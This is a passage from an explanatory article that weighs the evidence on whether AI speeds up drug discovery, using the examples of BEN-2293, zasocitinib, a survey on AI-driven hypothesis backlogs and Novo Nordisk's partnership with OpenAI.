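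BenevolentAI had a clearer failure two years earlier. Its software had identified a target for eczema, and the company designed BEN-2293 to block it. The drug was safe in Phase 2 but reduced neither itching nor inflammation more than a placebo did. Ziltivekimab, which came from conventional research, later failed in much the same way: the molecule worked as intended, but acting on its target didn't help patients.

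Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, has gone further than any of these. Nimbus Therapeutics designed it with software from Schrödinger that combines machine learning with physical calculations of how tightly a molecule binds. Takeda, which bought zasocitinib, announced in December 2025 that the drug had met its main goals in two Phase 3 trials. More than half of the patients taking it had at least a 90% improvement in their psoriasis after 16 weeks.

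Zasocitinib is good evidence that computers can help design a successful medicine, but not that they can choose a target, because an approved psoriasis drug from Bristol Myers Squibb already worked by blocking the same protein, TYK2. The design work also wasn't done by a general language model. Zasocitinib therefore fits the success rates Jayatunga and Roland reported, which suggest that AI is better at making molecules than at picking targets.

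### When ideas arrive faster than tests

A general model like GPT-Rosalind is supposed to help with the second of these by letting scientists examine more hypotheses. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu et al., September 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, nearly half of whom used AI every day. They said it saved them an average of almost seven hours a week.

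About 41% of respondents said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when AI makes the early stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages, such as testing and checking. The seven hours may be too high, because the scientists estimated their own time savings and Google sells AI, though Google has less reason to exaggerate the backlogs.

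Seven hours is about 17% of a 40-hour week. If only scientists' working time limited the first three stages of drug development, saving that share of it would shorten them by about nine months, or 6% of the total time to market. The real saving would be smaller, since cell and animal experiments and chemical reactions also take time.

Suppose a laboratory can test 20 hypotheses a month, and AI helps its scientists propose 30 a month instead of 20. After a year, the laboratory would have a backlog of 120 ideas, and a new idea would wait six months to be tested. Ranking ideas well is therefore more useful than producing them quickly, because the laboratory still completes only 20 tests a month and gains only if AI also helps it choose the best 20.

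Novo Nordisk's new autonomous laboratory near Boston could relieve some of this pressure by running more experiments, but it won't shorten the later queue for human trials. If twice as many candidates reach that stage, the company will have to either pay for twice as many trials and find patients for them, or be stricter about which candidates it accepts.

### How optimists and sceptics read the evidence

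Optimists such as Amodei, who expect AI to speed up medicine enormously, can fairly object that today's trial results come from older technology. Insilico chose rentosertib's target around 2019 or 2020, before any language model could carry out a research project. Models have since improved quickly, as scores on OpenAI's public medicinal chemistry benchmark show. Wu noted in September that AI drug discovery startups had raised a string of very large funding rounds, so investors apparently expect the next results to be better.

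The models have improved most at tasks that are rarely the reason drugs fail. They are still weak at choosing between compounds, and no benchmark tests whether acting on a target will help patients, because only a trial can establish that. The evidence a model could have read before the ZEUS trial suggested the wrong result. Large funding rounds reflect investors' expectations, which were also high for BenevolentAI and were not met.

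Sceptics point out that Phase 2 success rates haven't clearly risen and that most of the 13.5 years comes after early discovery. To them, a growing backlog of ideas may mean that AI is speeding up a part of research that wasn't causing the delay. They would add that a company that has lost its market lead has good reason to announce AI partnerships whether or not they work.

The sceptics' evidence on Phase 2 is thin, since Jayatunga and colleagues had only ten compounds. The calculation of time saved also assumes that the length of trials is fixed, but AI might shorten some of them by finding patients sooner or selecting those most likely to respond. And the models are cheap enough that they could pay for themselves many times over if they help Novo Nordisk abandon one bad drug a year earlier, or apply for approval of a good one a few months sooner.

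The sceptics have a stronger case about the next few years, since the only gains Novo Nordisk could demonstrate by 2028 or so are in documents, planning and trial management. To test for these gains, the company could spend a year randomly assigning comparable trials to teams that use OpenAI's models and teams that keep the existing process. It could then publish how many months each group took to get from the last patient visit to a finished study report, along with the errors that reviewers found.
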